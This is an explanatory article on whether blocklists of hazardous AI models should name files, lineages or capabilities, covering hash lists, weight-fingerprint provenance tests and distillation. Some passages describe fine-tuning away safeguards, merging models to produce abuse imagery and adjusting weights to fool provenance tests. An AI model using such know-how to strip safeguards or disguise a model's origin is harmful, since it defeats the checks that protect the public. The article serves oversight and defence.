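# Distilled and retrained copies of hazardous AI models: should a blocklist name files, lineages or capabilities?

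## What could a blocklist of dangerous models name?

A blocklist of AI models names models that websites, cloud companies or governments refuse to host or share because someone has judged them too hazardous. The idea comes from older lists of spam senders, malicious programs and known abuse images. Models are hard to list because people alter them, combine them and use them to train new ones. Whoever writes the list must therefore decide whether an entry refers to a single file, a family of models, or any model with a certain ability.

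The choice between naming files, lineages or capabilities matters most for models that share only their capabilities with the listed file. A developer can train a new model on a listed model's answers, or build a similar one from public data and code. Either method can produce a capable model with entirely different weights.

### Weights, hubs and the ways one model leads to another

An AI model consists mostly of a very long series of numbers called weights. Training starts with random values and gradually adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the training data. The model's architecture is the plan that sets the number of weights and how the computer combines them. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Developers of open-weight models let the public download the weights, while developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and let users send questions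 and receive answers.

Open-weight models spread largely through model hubs, websites that store and distribute model files. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and 2 million "Spaces", apps that let visitors use AI tools in a web browser, according to its *Hub documentation*. Civitai is a hub for image and video generators. A hub can refuse an upload or take a file down, which makes it the obvious place to apply a blocklist, but it cannot remove copies that people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with two OpenAI models. When an update to the closed model GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million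 times a month.

People can make one model from another in several ways. The simplest is to copy the files. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training, and can add abilities or remove safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. A merged model can be more dangerous than either of the originals. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidance from a child-safety nonprofit, describes offenders who merge a model meant for pictures of children with one meant for adult pornography. Compression makes a model smaller, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits.

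In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. The student can have a different architecture and start from random weights. In an independent rebuild, developers try to match an existing model without using it, by training a model from random weights on public data and code.

### Three possible targets

A **file list** identifies exact files by their cryptographic hashes, short codes that a standard formula computes from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Large models often come in several files, so listing one model may take several hashes. Renaming a file does not change its hash, and the chance that two different files share a hash by accident is negligible. A hub can therefore check uploads automatically with almost no risk of blocking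 the wrong file, and the keeper of the list can share the hashes without sharing the models. However, any change to a file produces a new hash, so an altered copy will not match the list.

A **lineage list** names a model and everything that descends from its weights, through any number of copies, fine-tunes, merges and compressions. Weight lineage runs in one direction, so if the listed model is a fine-tuned version of a harmless base model, the base and its other descendants stay off the list, however similar their weights are. Merges need a separate rule to settle whether a model counts if, for example, only a tenth of its weights come from a listed parent. The list also needs a way to establish descent that does not depend on the uploader's word. The technology company Cisco points out that developers can present a modified copy of someone else's model as one they trained from scratch,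 and that hubs often do not verify such claims. Tests that compare the weights themselves are meant to detect this.

A **capability list** covers any model that can do a particular dangerous thing, wherever the model came from. Its entries describe capabilities, and a model falls under an entry only after someone has tested it. Each entry has to specify how well the model must perform and with how much help from the user.

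The nearest working example is Thorn's scheme for image and video models. Category 1 models cannot generate child sexual abuse imagery. Category 2 covers models that can generate it when a user explicitly asks (2a), models that can do so even without such a request (2b), and models that someone has optimised to do so (2c). Thorn asks hubs to refuse 2c models outright. It would let 2a and 2b models return once their developers have added protections, or let a company run them on its own servers with filters, without releasing the weights. The scheme sorts models by both ability and purpose, and purpose can be hard to determine from a file. Invoke, a company that offers image-generation software, told Thorn that it could not reliably distinguish a model built to undress people in photographs from one that merely can, because it lacked context such as how the model's provider had advertised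 it.

### Model L and its six relatives

A fictional case makes the three targets easier to compare. Suppose a laboratory publishes L, an open-weight language model with 30 billion weights. Some weeks later, testers find that L can break into company networks with very little human help, and a blocklist names it. By then six related models are in circulation:

1. **The exact copy.** Someone downloads L's files and uploads them unchanged under another name.
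2. **The compressed copy.** A hobbyist stores each of L's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the model from about 60 gigabytes to about 15 so that it fits on a home computer.
3. **The fine-tuned version.** A company trains L further on its customer-service records and leaves the break-in ability intact.
4. **The defused version.** A safety team trains L further until the break-in ability no longer shows up in tests, and publishes the result for ordinary use.
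5. **The student.** A developer puts a large number of questions to L and trains a new model, with a different architecture and random starting weights, on the answers.
6. **The rebuild.** A research group that has never used L trains a model from random weights on public data and code, aiming to match L's published test scores.

How much of L's dangerous ability the student or the rebuild acquires has to be measured, and the answer may differ from one student to the next. The defused version is a hard case for a different reason, because its makers want it in circulation and a list that blocks it punishes work that a safety-minded regulator would like to see. But Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a dangerous ability that no longer shows up in tests may reappear.

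### Two meanings of "derived from"

People who argue about blocklists often use "derived from" for two different relationships between models. A model can inherit another model's weights, as the compressed copy inherits L's in rounded form. It can also learn from another model's outputs, as the student did when it was trained on L's answers without copying any of L's weights.

Building on a model's weights requires the weight files, but training a new model on its outputs requires only its answers, which the owner of a closed model may sell to anyone with an account. Developers in many countries can therefore train models on a closed model's answers even though its weights have never left the company's servers. Taking down weight files doesn't prevent this kind of copying.

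Even specialists conflate being built from another model's weights with being trained to imitate that model. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit judges whether two models share an origin, mainly by comparing their weights. In a trial on 111 pairs of models it made four errors, one of which was failing to match a twelve-layer model with a distilled version that had four layers of half the width. Cisco therefore seems to have counted a distilled model as a relative of its teacher, and it attributes such errors to a fundamental limit of comparing weights. It classed independent reproductions, such as OpenLLaMA and Meta's Llama 2, as unrelated, and so did the tool. Missing the distilled model was an error only if "derived" includes models trained to imitate another.

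Some models both inherit a teacher's weights and learn from its outputs. For example, a developer may copy a few of the teacher's layers into the student as a starting point and then train it on the teacher's answers. L's student started from random weights, so it is derived from L only through L's outputs. The rebuild is derived from L in neither way, although it may resemble L closely in use. Using separate words avoids most of the confusion. A model *descends* from L if it inherits L's weights, and a developer *distils* a model from L by training it on L's outputs.

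### What hubs do today

A shared list of hazardous weight files exists for one hazard, child sexual abuse imagery. Thorn keeps a dataset of hashes of models known to produce it, offers access on request and warns that the dataset covers only a subset of such models. No comparable list is known for models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities. For other hazards, hubs rely on content rules, user reports, internal lists and scans for malicious code.

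Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025), which collects firms' own accounts of the year to April 2025, describes how two companies use hash lists. Invoke checks uploads against Thorn's list and had blocked none, because no user had tried to upload a listed model to its hosted service. Invoke does not distribute models to the public, so its result reveals little about how such models spread. Civitai, which does, keeps its own list. When a user report leads Civitai to remove a model, the company adds the model's hash to the list, blocks later uploads of the same file and searches its existing collection daily for further copies. It reported removing 258 models optimised for abuse imagery and stopping 380 attempts to upload such models. People evidently re-upload unchanged files often enough for exact matching to catch some. The figures cannot show how many altered versions got through. *Child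 Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, calls for hashing methods that still work after minor modifications to a model.

The same report gives "Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its derivatives" as its example of models capable of producing abuse imagery, which defines the hazard by lineage, as descent from one widely used image generator. Civitai said it was working on protections for that whole family but had so far applied them to only one series of models. It did not test newly uploaded models for the capability before hosting them, and it blamed hardware limits and the lack of automated tests for its failure to check those it already hosted. Thorn's *Safety by Design*, a review published in October 2025, found that hubs more widely were not consistently evaluating models before making them available.

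According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file whenever someone uploads or changes it, and since October 2025 it has also displayed results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that analyses suspicious files. These scans address a different danger, which is that a file could infect the computer of whoever downloads it. L would pass them because nothing in its files attacks the computer that opens them.

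Hugging Face relies on rules and complaints to deal with what a model can do. Its content policy requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that their content could help generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material (*Hugging Face Content Policy*, August 2026 version, archived by ConductAtlas). The company can remove content and suspend accounts. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion about it (Hugging Face, *Moderation*). Hugging Face has listed several responses to models that its community flags as high risk: showing the model less prominently, asking for it to be made private, restricting who may download it, or disabling access.

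How well this works is disputed. In July, Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face about research by the watchdog AI Forensics into Spaces, the apps that run on its site. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces had readily undressed a woman in a photograph. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, 3 percent showed signs of checking their outputs, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. Hugging Face had reportedly answered that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was technically impossible. An operator can see the requests made to an app on the site, but Hugging Face cannot monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

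One hub's decision also doesn't bind another. After Civitai banned models made to depict real people, under pressure from payment processors, its users organised to save the models and uploaded copies elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some of the tools for tracking files across sites already exist. Civitai's *Model versions* documents a public service that takes a file's hash and returns the matching model. Organisations that fight abuse imagery have shared hashes on a large scale, and the Internet Watch Foundation offers AI companies a list of more than 2.8 million, according to its *Generative AI Model Providers* page. Those hashes identify images, however, so a hub that checked every upload against them would still accept models that generate new abuse images.

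## How can a test tell that one model's weights came from another's?

Anyone who holds both models' weights can show that one set came from the other if the two are too similar for chance to explain. Developers who train the same architecture from different random starting values end up with very different weights, even if they use the same data. Fine-tuning an existing model, by contrast, usually changes its weights only slightly.

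A weight fingerprint is a measurement of a model's weights that stays similar in its descendants. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes one that could tell apart models with different random starting values even when the models had learned from identical data.

### The arithmetic of resemblance

A model keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The simplest way to compare two matrices A and B of the same shape is to compute their cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of entries in matching positions, divided by the product of the two matrices' lengths. A matrix's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine similarity is 1 if B is A multiplied by a positive number, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

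A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. If A and B contain independent random numbers centred on zero, positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the similarity averages zero. It typically deviates from zero by one divided by the square root of the number of entries, which is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. If fine-tuning adds to A a change that is 1 percent as long as A and points in an unrelated direction, the similarity between the old and new matrices is 1/√(1 + 0.01²), or about 0.99995. Even a change as long as A would leave a similarity of about 0.71, nearly 2,900 typical deviations from zero.

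Training gives even unrelated models some structure in common, so real models are more similar than the idealised calculation predicts. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.089 between Llama 2 and its independent reproduction OpenLLaMA, and 0.158 between Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which two different companies trained. Both figures are hundreds of times larger than 1/4,096. A tester who relied on that calculation would declare both pairs related, so testers have to set the threshold using measurements of real, unrelated models.

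Thakur and Khoury remove much of the structure that separately trained models share before comparing them. In most current language models, each layer adds a correction to the values passing through it, and training tends to give these corrections a similar overall shape whatever the starting weights were. For each layer, they multiply the matrix that leads out by the matrix that leads in, subtract the average of the resulting square matrix's diagonal entries from each of those entries, and compare what remains. Llama 2's chat version and Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, both scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336. None of seven independently trained models with the same dimensions scored above 0.0004.

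The same method does not detect a model that learned only from another's outputs. Thakur and Khoury trained small language models of about 30 million weights, then trained students from scratch to imitate them. The students scored an average of 0.002 against their teachers, about the same as unrelated models. The lowest-scoring true descendant, from which the researchers had removed 70 percent of the weights, scored 0.855.

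The score can also help a blocklist's keeper assess merged models. In small test networks, it rose steadily with the share of layers copied from a parent, or with the parent's share in an average. The blocklist could therefore use the score to cover merged models once a certain fraction comes from L, although the score cannot show which model each layer came from.

### When there is nothing to line up

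Cosine similarity multiplies each entry of one matrix by the corresponding entry of the other. If L's matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and another model's is 2,048 by 2,048, no rule determines which entries correspond, so the similarity is undefined rather than low. Models with different numbers of layers raise the same problem, because a 20-layer model has no obvious counterpart to L's 25th layer.

Two models with the same architecture may not have weights that line up either. A layer's hidden units, the intermediate values it computes, have no natural order, so someone can rearrange them together with their weights without changing the model's answers. When Thakur and Khoury did this to fine-tuned versions of four well-known models, ordinary cosine similarity lost more than 93 percent of its signal. Their own score did not change, because multiplying the two matrices cancels out the rearrangement.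 The score still requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width.

Someone hiding a model's origin can do more than rearrange its weights. In an experiment on a small network, Thakur and Khoury adjusted the weights specifically to hide where they came from. This lowered the score to the level of an unrelated model while raising the network's error by only 1.5 percent. Pushing the score reliably below that level raised the error by 12 percent. It is not clear how much the same method would degrade a model the size of L.

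### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco released its Model Provenance Kit, a free program that runs on ordinary processors, in April 2026. It can compare two models directly or compare one with a database of fingerprints for about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. A blocklist could use such a database, since a hub would need only L's fingerprint, not a copy of L.

The kit first reads the configuration files, which record each model's architecture. If these do not settle whether the models are related, it computes five signals from the weights. Two of these signals concern embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model stores for each token (a word or piece of a word). Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* documentation describes the calculations as follows.

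| Signal | What the kit measures in each model | How it compares two models |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding Anchor Similarity | How similar a chosen set of tokens' embeddings are to one another | Correlation between the two tables of similarities |
| Embedding Norm Distribution | How the lengths of all the embeddings are distributed | Cosine similarity of the two histograms |
| Norm Layer Fingerprint | The weights of the small layers that rescale values between larger ones | Cosine similarity |
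| Layer Energy Profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer, from first to last | Correlation between the two profiles |
| Weight-Value Cosine | A signature of the weight values in each layer | Average cosine similarity over the layers both models have |

The first signal partly avoids the problem of mismatched shapes. Two models may store the word "river" as lists of numbers of different lengths, which can't be compared directly. But a test can measure how similar "river" is to "bank" within each model, and do the same for every other pair of chosen tokens. This produces a table of the same size for each model. According to Cisco, the pattern of similarities is unique to a training run and survives fine-tuning. The rescaling layers are also useful because fine-tuning barely changes them.

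The signals that reduce many weights to a few numbers are cruder. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which proposes a more detailed fingerprint based on the directions in which each matrix acts, argues that coarse summaries of the weights often fail to tell models apart. Cisco deals with this by combining the signals in a weighted average between 0 and 1. The kit leaves out any signal it cannot compute, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, and gives the others more weight. Shared vocabulary does not count toward the score, because unrelated developers often use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

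The first stage is less trustworthy than the second because it doesn't compare any weights. If two configuration files describe exactly the same architecture, or the same family with matching dimensions, the kit reports a confirmed match. This saves time on ordinary fine-tuned versions. But a group rebuilding L might copy its published architecture exactly, and the kit could then report a relationship that does not exist. A hub testing for descent would do better to rely on the weight score alone.

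Cisco tested its toolkit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and counted a score of 0.70 or more as a match. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that 96.4 percent of verdicts were correct, 98.1 percent of reported matches were real, and the toolkit found 94.6 percent of the related pairs. This means it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It identified every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed version. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes in architecture, such as distillation into a smaller model or rebuilding the vocabulary for further training in a specialised field, but this explains the three misses better than the false match.

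These figures probably overstate the kit's accuracy. Cisco set the weight of each signal using a benchmark of 111 pairs, apparently the same pairs it tested on, so the results show how well the formula fits those pairs, not how well it would work on new ones. One false match in 56 is a rate of 1.8 percent. If that rate held across the 3 million models on Hugging Face, checking them all against L would produce more than 50,000 false matches. The true rate is likely to be lower, because Cisco deliberately chose difficult pairs, and a single error is a poor basis for any estimate. Still, a hub would need a second check before blocking models on this score.

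The kit's verdict that OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 are unrelated is correct about descent, but any lineage list can miss an unrelated model with the same capability. If Llama 2 had been on a blocklist for something it could do, and OpenLLaMA could do the same, a lineage list would not have covered OpenLLaMA, even with a perfect test of descent.

### What Cisco counts as a relationship

A score can be right or wrong only against a definition, and Cisco has published one, the Model Provenance Constitution. It defines provenance as the verifiable history of how a model's trained weights came about. Cisco lists five conditions, any one of which links two models:

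- one model's training started from the other's trained weights;
- one model is a distilled student of the other;
- someone produced one from the other by a mechanical change such as compression, merging or conversion to another format;
- the two are identical, byte for byte;
- a chain of such steps connects them.

Eight kinds of resemblance do not make two models related. One is independent reproduction, and Cisco's example is OpenLLaMA and Llama 2. Another is belonging to the same family but differing in size, and a third is sharing a family name but having learned from different collections of text. The other five are separate training runs that happen to use the same random seed, similar designs that different teams arrived at independently, matching dimensions, a shared vocabulary and a shared training objective. The rule on sizes is awkward for a blocklist. If L's laboratory had also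 trained a 70-billion-weight model from scratch on the same data, that model would count as unrelated to L, although it would probably be more dangerous.

The second condition in Cisco's definition fits badly with the rest, because it can count a teacher and a student as related even if they share no weights. Cisco's kit also examines tokenizers, but it bases its verdict on architecture and weights alone, so it cannot reliably detect this relationship.

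The boundary is hard to locate even in theory. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Models don't have passports*, a joint study by Cisco and the company VAIL, that under the Constitution "formal distillation" creates a link but training on synthetic data (text that another model generated) does not. But a common way to distil a model is to train it on text that the teacher generated, so L's student could fall on either side of the boundary.

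Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence for a link: documentation from the releasing organisation, direct verification of the files, and outside expert analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. When the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco treats the models as unrelated by default. It reasons that a false accusation does immediate damage, through a licensing dispute or a security alert, while later reviews and audits can catch a missed relationship. That makes sense for licensing, but with a hazardous model like L, people can keep downloading a missed copy until someone notices it. A hub might reasonably reverse the default for a short time and hold back an upload that resembles L until a person has looked at it.

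### Tests with a known error rate

Thresholds like Cisco's 0.70 come from experience with particular models, and a regulator cannot tell from them how often the test will wrongly flag an unrelated developer's model. Thakur and Khoury set their threshold at the highest score among models they know to be unrelated, but with seven such models the lowest false-match rate they can certify is one in eight, however wide the gap between the scores.

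Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) get round this shortage in *Independence Tests for Language Models* by making their own comparison models. They randomly shuffle the hidden units of one of the two models. Ordinary training treats all the hidden units in a layer alike, so it could equally well have produced any of the shuffled versions. If the two models are independent, the original should resemble the second model no more closely than the shuffled versions do. The probability that it would resemble the second model more closely than all of 99 shuffled versions by luck is then 1 in 100. This probability, called a p-value, is exact whatever data either developer used.

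Much smaller p-values would take an impractical number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also have a faster version of the test. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, the first unit tends to pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on, while in unrelated models the order is random. The test measures this agreement in every layer and combines the results into a single p-value for the two models.

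The researchers tried these tests on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The faster tests gave tiny p-values for all 69 related pairs, several of them too small for the computer to represent. One of the models was Llemma, whose weights were trained on 750 billion more tokens after Llama 2, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The tests also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2. OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 again came out as independent.

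Zhu and colleagues then tested something close to the best possible rebuild. They trained two 7-billion-weight models with the same architecture, data and method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, the p-values were scattered much as they would be for any unrelated pair. So even if a group obtained L's training data and followed its recipe exactly, its model would look unrelated to L in these tests if it started from its own random weights.

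The exact tests limit false accusations but not missed copies. They need two models with the same architecture, and someone can make them fail by rearranging a fine-tuned model's hidden units. Zhu and colleagues offer a second kind of test for those cases. In Llama-style models, many layers contain two matrices that process the same input, and the model multiplies their results unit by unit. Anyone who rearranges one matrix therefore has to rearrange the other in the same way to keep the model working. The test pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

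This method works on models of different widths. The researchers used it to identify which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta made by cutting the larger model down. It also still detected the link when they replaced single layers of a fine-tuned model with new ones trained from scratch. However, its error rate is no longer mathematically proven, although on 141 independent model pairs the results were distributed as true p-values would be.

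None of these methods shows which model came first. A match can mean that a model descends from L, that L descends from it, or that both have the same parent. If L is a fine-tuned version of a harmless base model, the whole family will match, including thousands of models unrelated to L's dangerous ability. Release dates and documentation can settle some cases. Thakur and Khoury also find that their score falls as models grow more distant, so an upload that resembles L much more than the base is more likely to have come from L. That resemblance is a reason to investigate the upload, but it doesn't prove that the upload came from L.

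### Testing without the suspect's weights

The tests described so far cannot be used if a company runs a modified copy of L on its own servers and never releases the files. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order of the training data instead. Every passage in the training data leaves some trace in a language model, but later passages leave a stronger one, so the model assigns them slightly higher probabilities.

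Developers normally shuffle their training data into a random order. A model unrelated to L should not systematically assign higher probability to passages that came later in L's training than to earlier ones. The tester therefore measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of a sample of L's training passages, and checks whether it rises with the passage's position in the training order. As with the shuffled units, randomness in the original training gives an exact p-value.

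Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, whose base models have 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases the p-value was at most about one in 100 million. They can also test a suspect model using only text it generated. One method needs only a few hundred tokens of that text, but the tester has to repeat the last part of the original training several times on reshuffled data. Another avoids the retraining but needs several hundred thousand tokens.

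The main obstacle to using this test for a blocklist is that it requires a record of L's training data in the order it was used. L's developer would have that record and could supply it if willing. Few outsiders could reconstruct it, so the test could not be used for a listed model whose makers are anonymous.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different case, in which an investigator has a suspect model and a pool of possible ancestors. The method gives them all the same prompts and measures how similar each candidate's answers are to the suspect's. If the most similar candidate is more similar than chance would explain, the method adds it to a set of probable ancestors and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when the remaining candidates look equally similar to the suspect. Given enough prompts, the set contains every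 true ancestor with a probability the investigator chooses in advance, such as 95 percent.

The researchers collected 455 models from Hugging Face, each with at most 3 billion weights. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the set included both in 96 percent of cases and had 2.1 members on average. The method offers a guarantee against missing an ancestor, whereas Zhu and colleagues offer one against false accusation. The method's guarantee depends on unrelated candidates being about equally distant from the suspect. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. A rebuild of L could therefore end up in the set without inheriting any weights.

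### One company's weights, another's teaching

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B shows what a weight test finds when a model has two sources. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took a Qwen model from its competitor Alibaba and trained it further on answers from R1, DeepSeek's own, much larger reasoning model. The resulting model has somewhat altered Qwen weights and works through problems in a way it learned from R1.

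A lineage test will identify Qwen as the student's ancestor but will miss R1, because no weights passed from R1 to the student. R1's architecture is also so different that a direct comparison of weights would be undefined. The test would therefore flag the student if a blocklist named Qwen. If the list instead named R1, perhaps because of an ability that the student had learned from R1's answers, the test would return only Qwen, an unlisted model from another company. Because Qwen is a genuine ancestor, an investigator may wrongly assume that the ability came from it too.

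NVIDIA later used the model as the starting point for AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which Chang and colleagues classify among the models with Qwen weights. That is correct for their purpose of studying the descent of weights, but the classification does not show DeepSeek's contribution.

Their study tested whether Qwen ancestry remains detectable after NVIDIA has trained a model further and released it under NVIDIA's name. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are useful for this because NVIDIA documents which ones started from Qwen, which from Meta's Llama and which from its own weights. Using the weight score from Cisco's kit, the researchers found the 15 nearest neighbours of each of 37 Nemotron models in a catalogue of 184. VAIL used a fingerprint based on how models respond to fixed inputs, and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 46 Nemotron models in a catalogue of 1,159.

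| | Qwen's share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen's share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron models built on Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Nemotron models built on Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order that NVIDIA's documentation predicts, which is very unlikely to be chance. The weight results are much weaker for judging a single model. Of the 15 models nearest to a Nemotron built on Qwen, about three were Qwen models on average. The share ranged from 7 to 33 percent, both for these Nemotrons and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. No cut-off could therefore separate the two groups model by model, so a hub would have to go back to comparing each upload directly with the listed model.

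The two methods' results differ most for the models with NVIDIA's own weights. Their weights are no closer to Qwen's than the catalogue average, but their behaviour is noticeably closer. NVIDIA has said it used Qwen models to generate some of its training data, so the similar behaviour could come from training on Qwen's output rather than from inheriting its weights. Chang and colleagues mention that possibility, but they cannot rule out that the difference between the methods' results comes from the two catalogues or from the way each company builds its fingerprints.

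## How does distillation pass on a capability without passing on weights?

A distilled student model can gain ability from its teacher without inheriting any of the teacher's weights. A blocklist of files or lineages would miss whatever ability the student gains this way.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The river burst its", and the teacher gives "banks" a probability of 0.7, "dam" 0.2 and "levee" 0.1. A partly trained student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The developer measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities and changes the student's weights to shrink it.

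The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) averages over all the positions in a text:

loss = (1/n) Σₖ Σᵥ pₖ(v) · ln( pₖ(v) / qₖ(v) )

Here n is the number of positions, pₖ(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position k, and qₖ(v) is the student's. In the river example, the single position contributes 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085. The loss is zero only when both models assign the same probabilities at every position. Training reduces the loss by raising the student's score for tokens it gives too little probability, such as "banks", and lowering its score for tokens it gives too much.

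*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the classic paper on the method, adds a setting called temperature. Dividing every score by a temperature of 2 before applying softmax flattens the teacher's probabilities to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the student learns more from how the teacher ranks the less likely words. This also weakens the training signal by a factor of roughly the temperature squared. To compensate, the method multiplies the loss for matching the teacher by the same factor when combining it with ordinary training on correct answers.

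### Learning from text alone

Anyone who has an open-weight model can read its probabilities, but the owner of a closed model may return only text. When only text is available, a developer saves the teacher's answers and trains the student to give each token in them a high probability, as in ordinary training on text that people wrote. The loss at each position is −ln q(v), where v is the token the teacher chose and q(v) is the probability the student gives it.

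Training on the teacher's text and training on its probabilities have the same target. If the teacher continues the river sentence many times, it will choose "banks" about 70 percent of the time. The average text loss will then equal the KL divergence plus an amount that depends only on the teacher, so lowering one lowers the other. Learning from text is slower because each position shows a single choice instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that students picked up a teacher's trait in fewer training steps from probabilities than from text.

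Neither loss includes the teacher's weights, number of layers or width. Matching probabilities requires the two models to have overlapping vocabularies, though training on text does not. Tang and colleagues handle different tokenizers by comparing probabilities only for the tokens on which both agree. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used R1's answers to train Qwen and Llama models with as few as 1.5 billion weights.

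### Students that start from the teacher's layers

Companies that distil their own models often start the student with some of the parent model's weights. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models made this way. Their developers cut parts out of a larger parent, Mistral Small 3.1, and used what remained as the students' starting weights. They then trained each student to match the parent's scores. The paper notes that one can view the whole process as continued training of the parent.

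This saves a great deal of training. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which shrinks a Polish-language model in the same way, reports that the technique needs less than 3 percent of the original training data. The technique can also work when the student and teacher have different architectures. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) assembles an ordinary model from parts of a mixture-of-experts teacher, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and then distils the teacher into it. A student may therefore have inherited parts of its teacher even if its architecture is unfamiliar.

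All these students descend from their teachers, so a lineage list would cover them if a test could find the inherited pieces, as Zhu and colleagues did with the layers that Meta cut out of Llama 3.1. Someone who has only a closed model's answers cannot make a student this way, but they can start from a third party's open weights, as DeepSeek did with Qwen. Most of the published scores come from students of that kind, so they show how much a teacher's answers add to a model that has already learned a good deal. L's student in the fictional case started from random weights and would first have to learn language itself, so its developer would need far more text than these experiments used.

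### How much a student gains

Early results suggested that student models mostly learned their teachers' style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitation improved an open model's style and instruction following, but improved its factual accuracy, coding and problem solving much less. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble seeing the difference. The paper pointed to the large gap between ChatGPT and LLaMA, the open model of the day, and concluded that groups with equally capable base models could easily imitate each other's models.

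Results from 2025 show much larger gains in the areas where imitation had disappointed. DeepSeek's R1 works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek collected 800,000 samples, most of them examples of this reasoning, and fine-tuned six open models on them. It did not train these six models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems repeatedly and is rewarded for its successes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests: AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students; GPQA Diamond, which has PhD-level science questions; and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

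| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
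| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The model in the second-to-last row had no teacher. DeepSeek gave this 32-billion-weight Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to see whether it could match the student of the same size, and it fell well short. Training on R1's answers therefore gave the student ability that long and expensive reinforcement learning had not given the other model.

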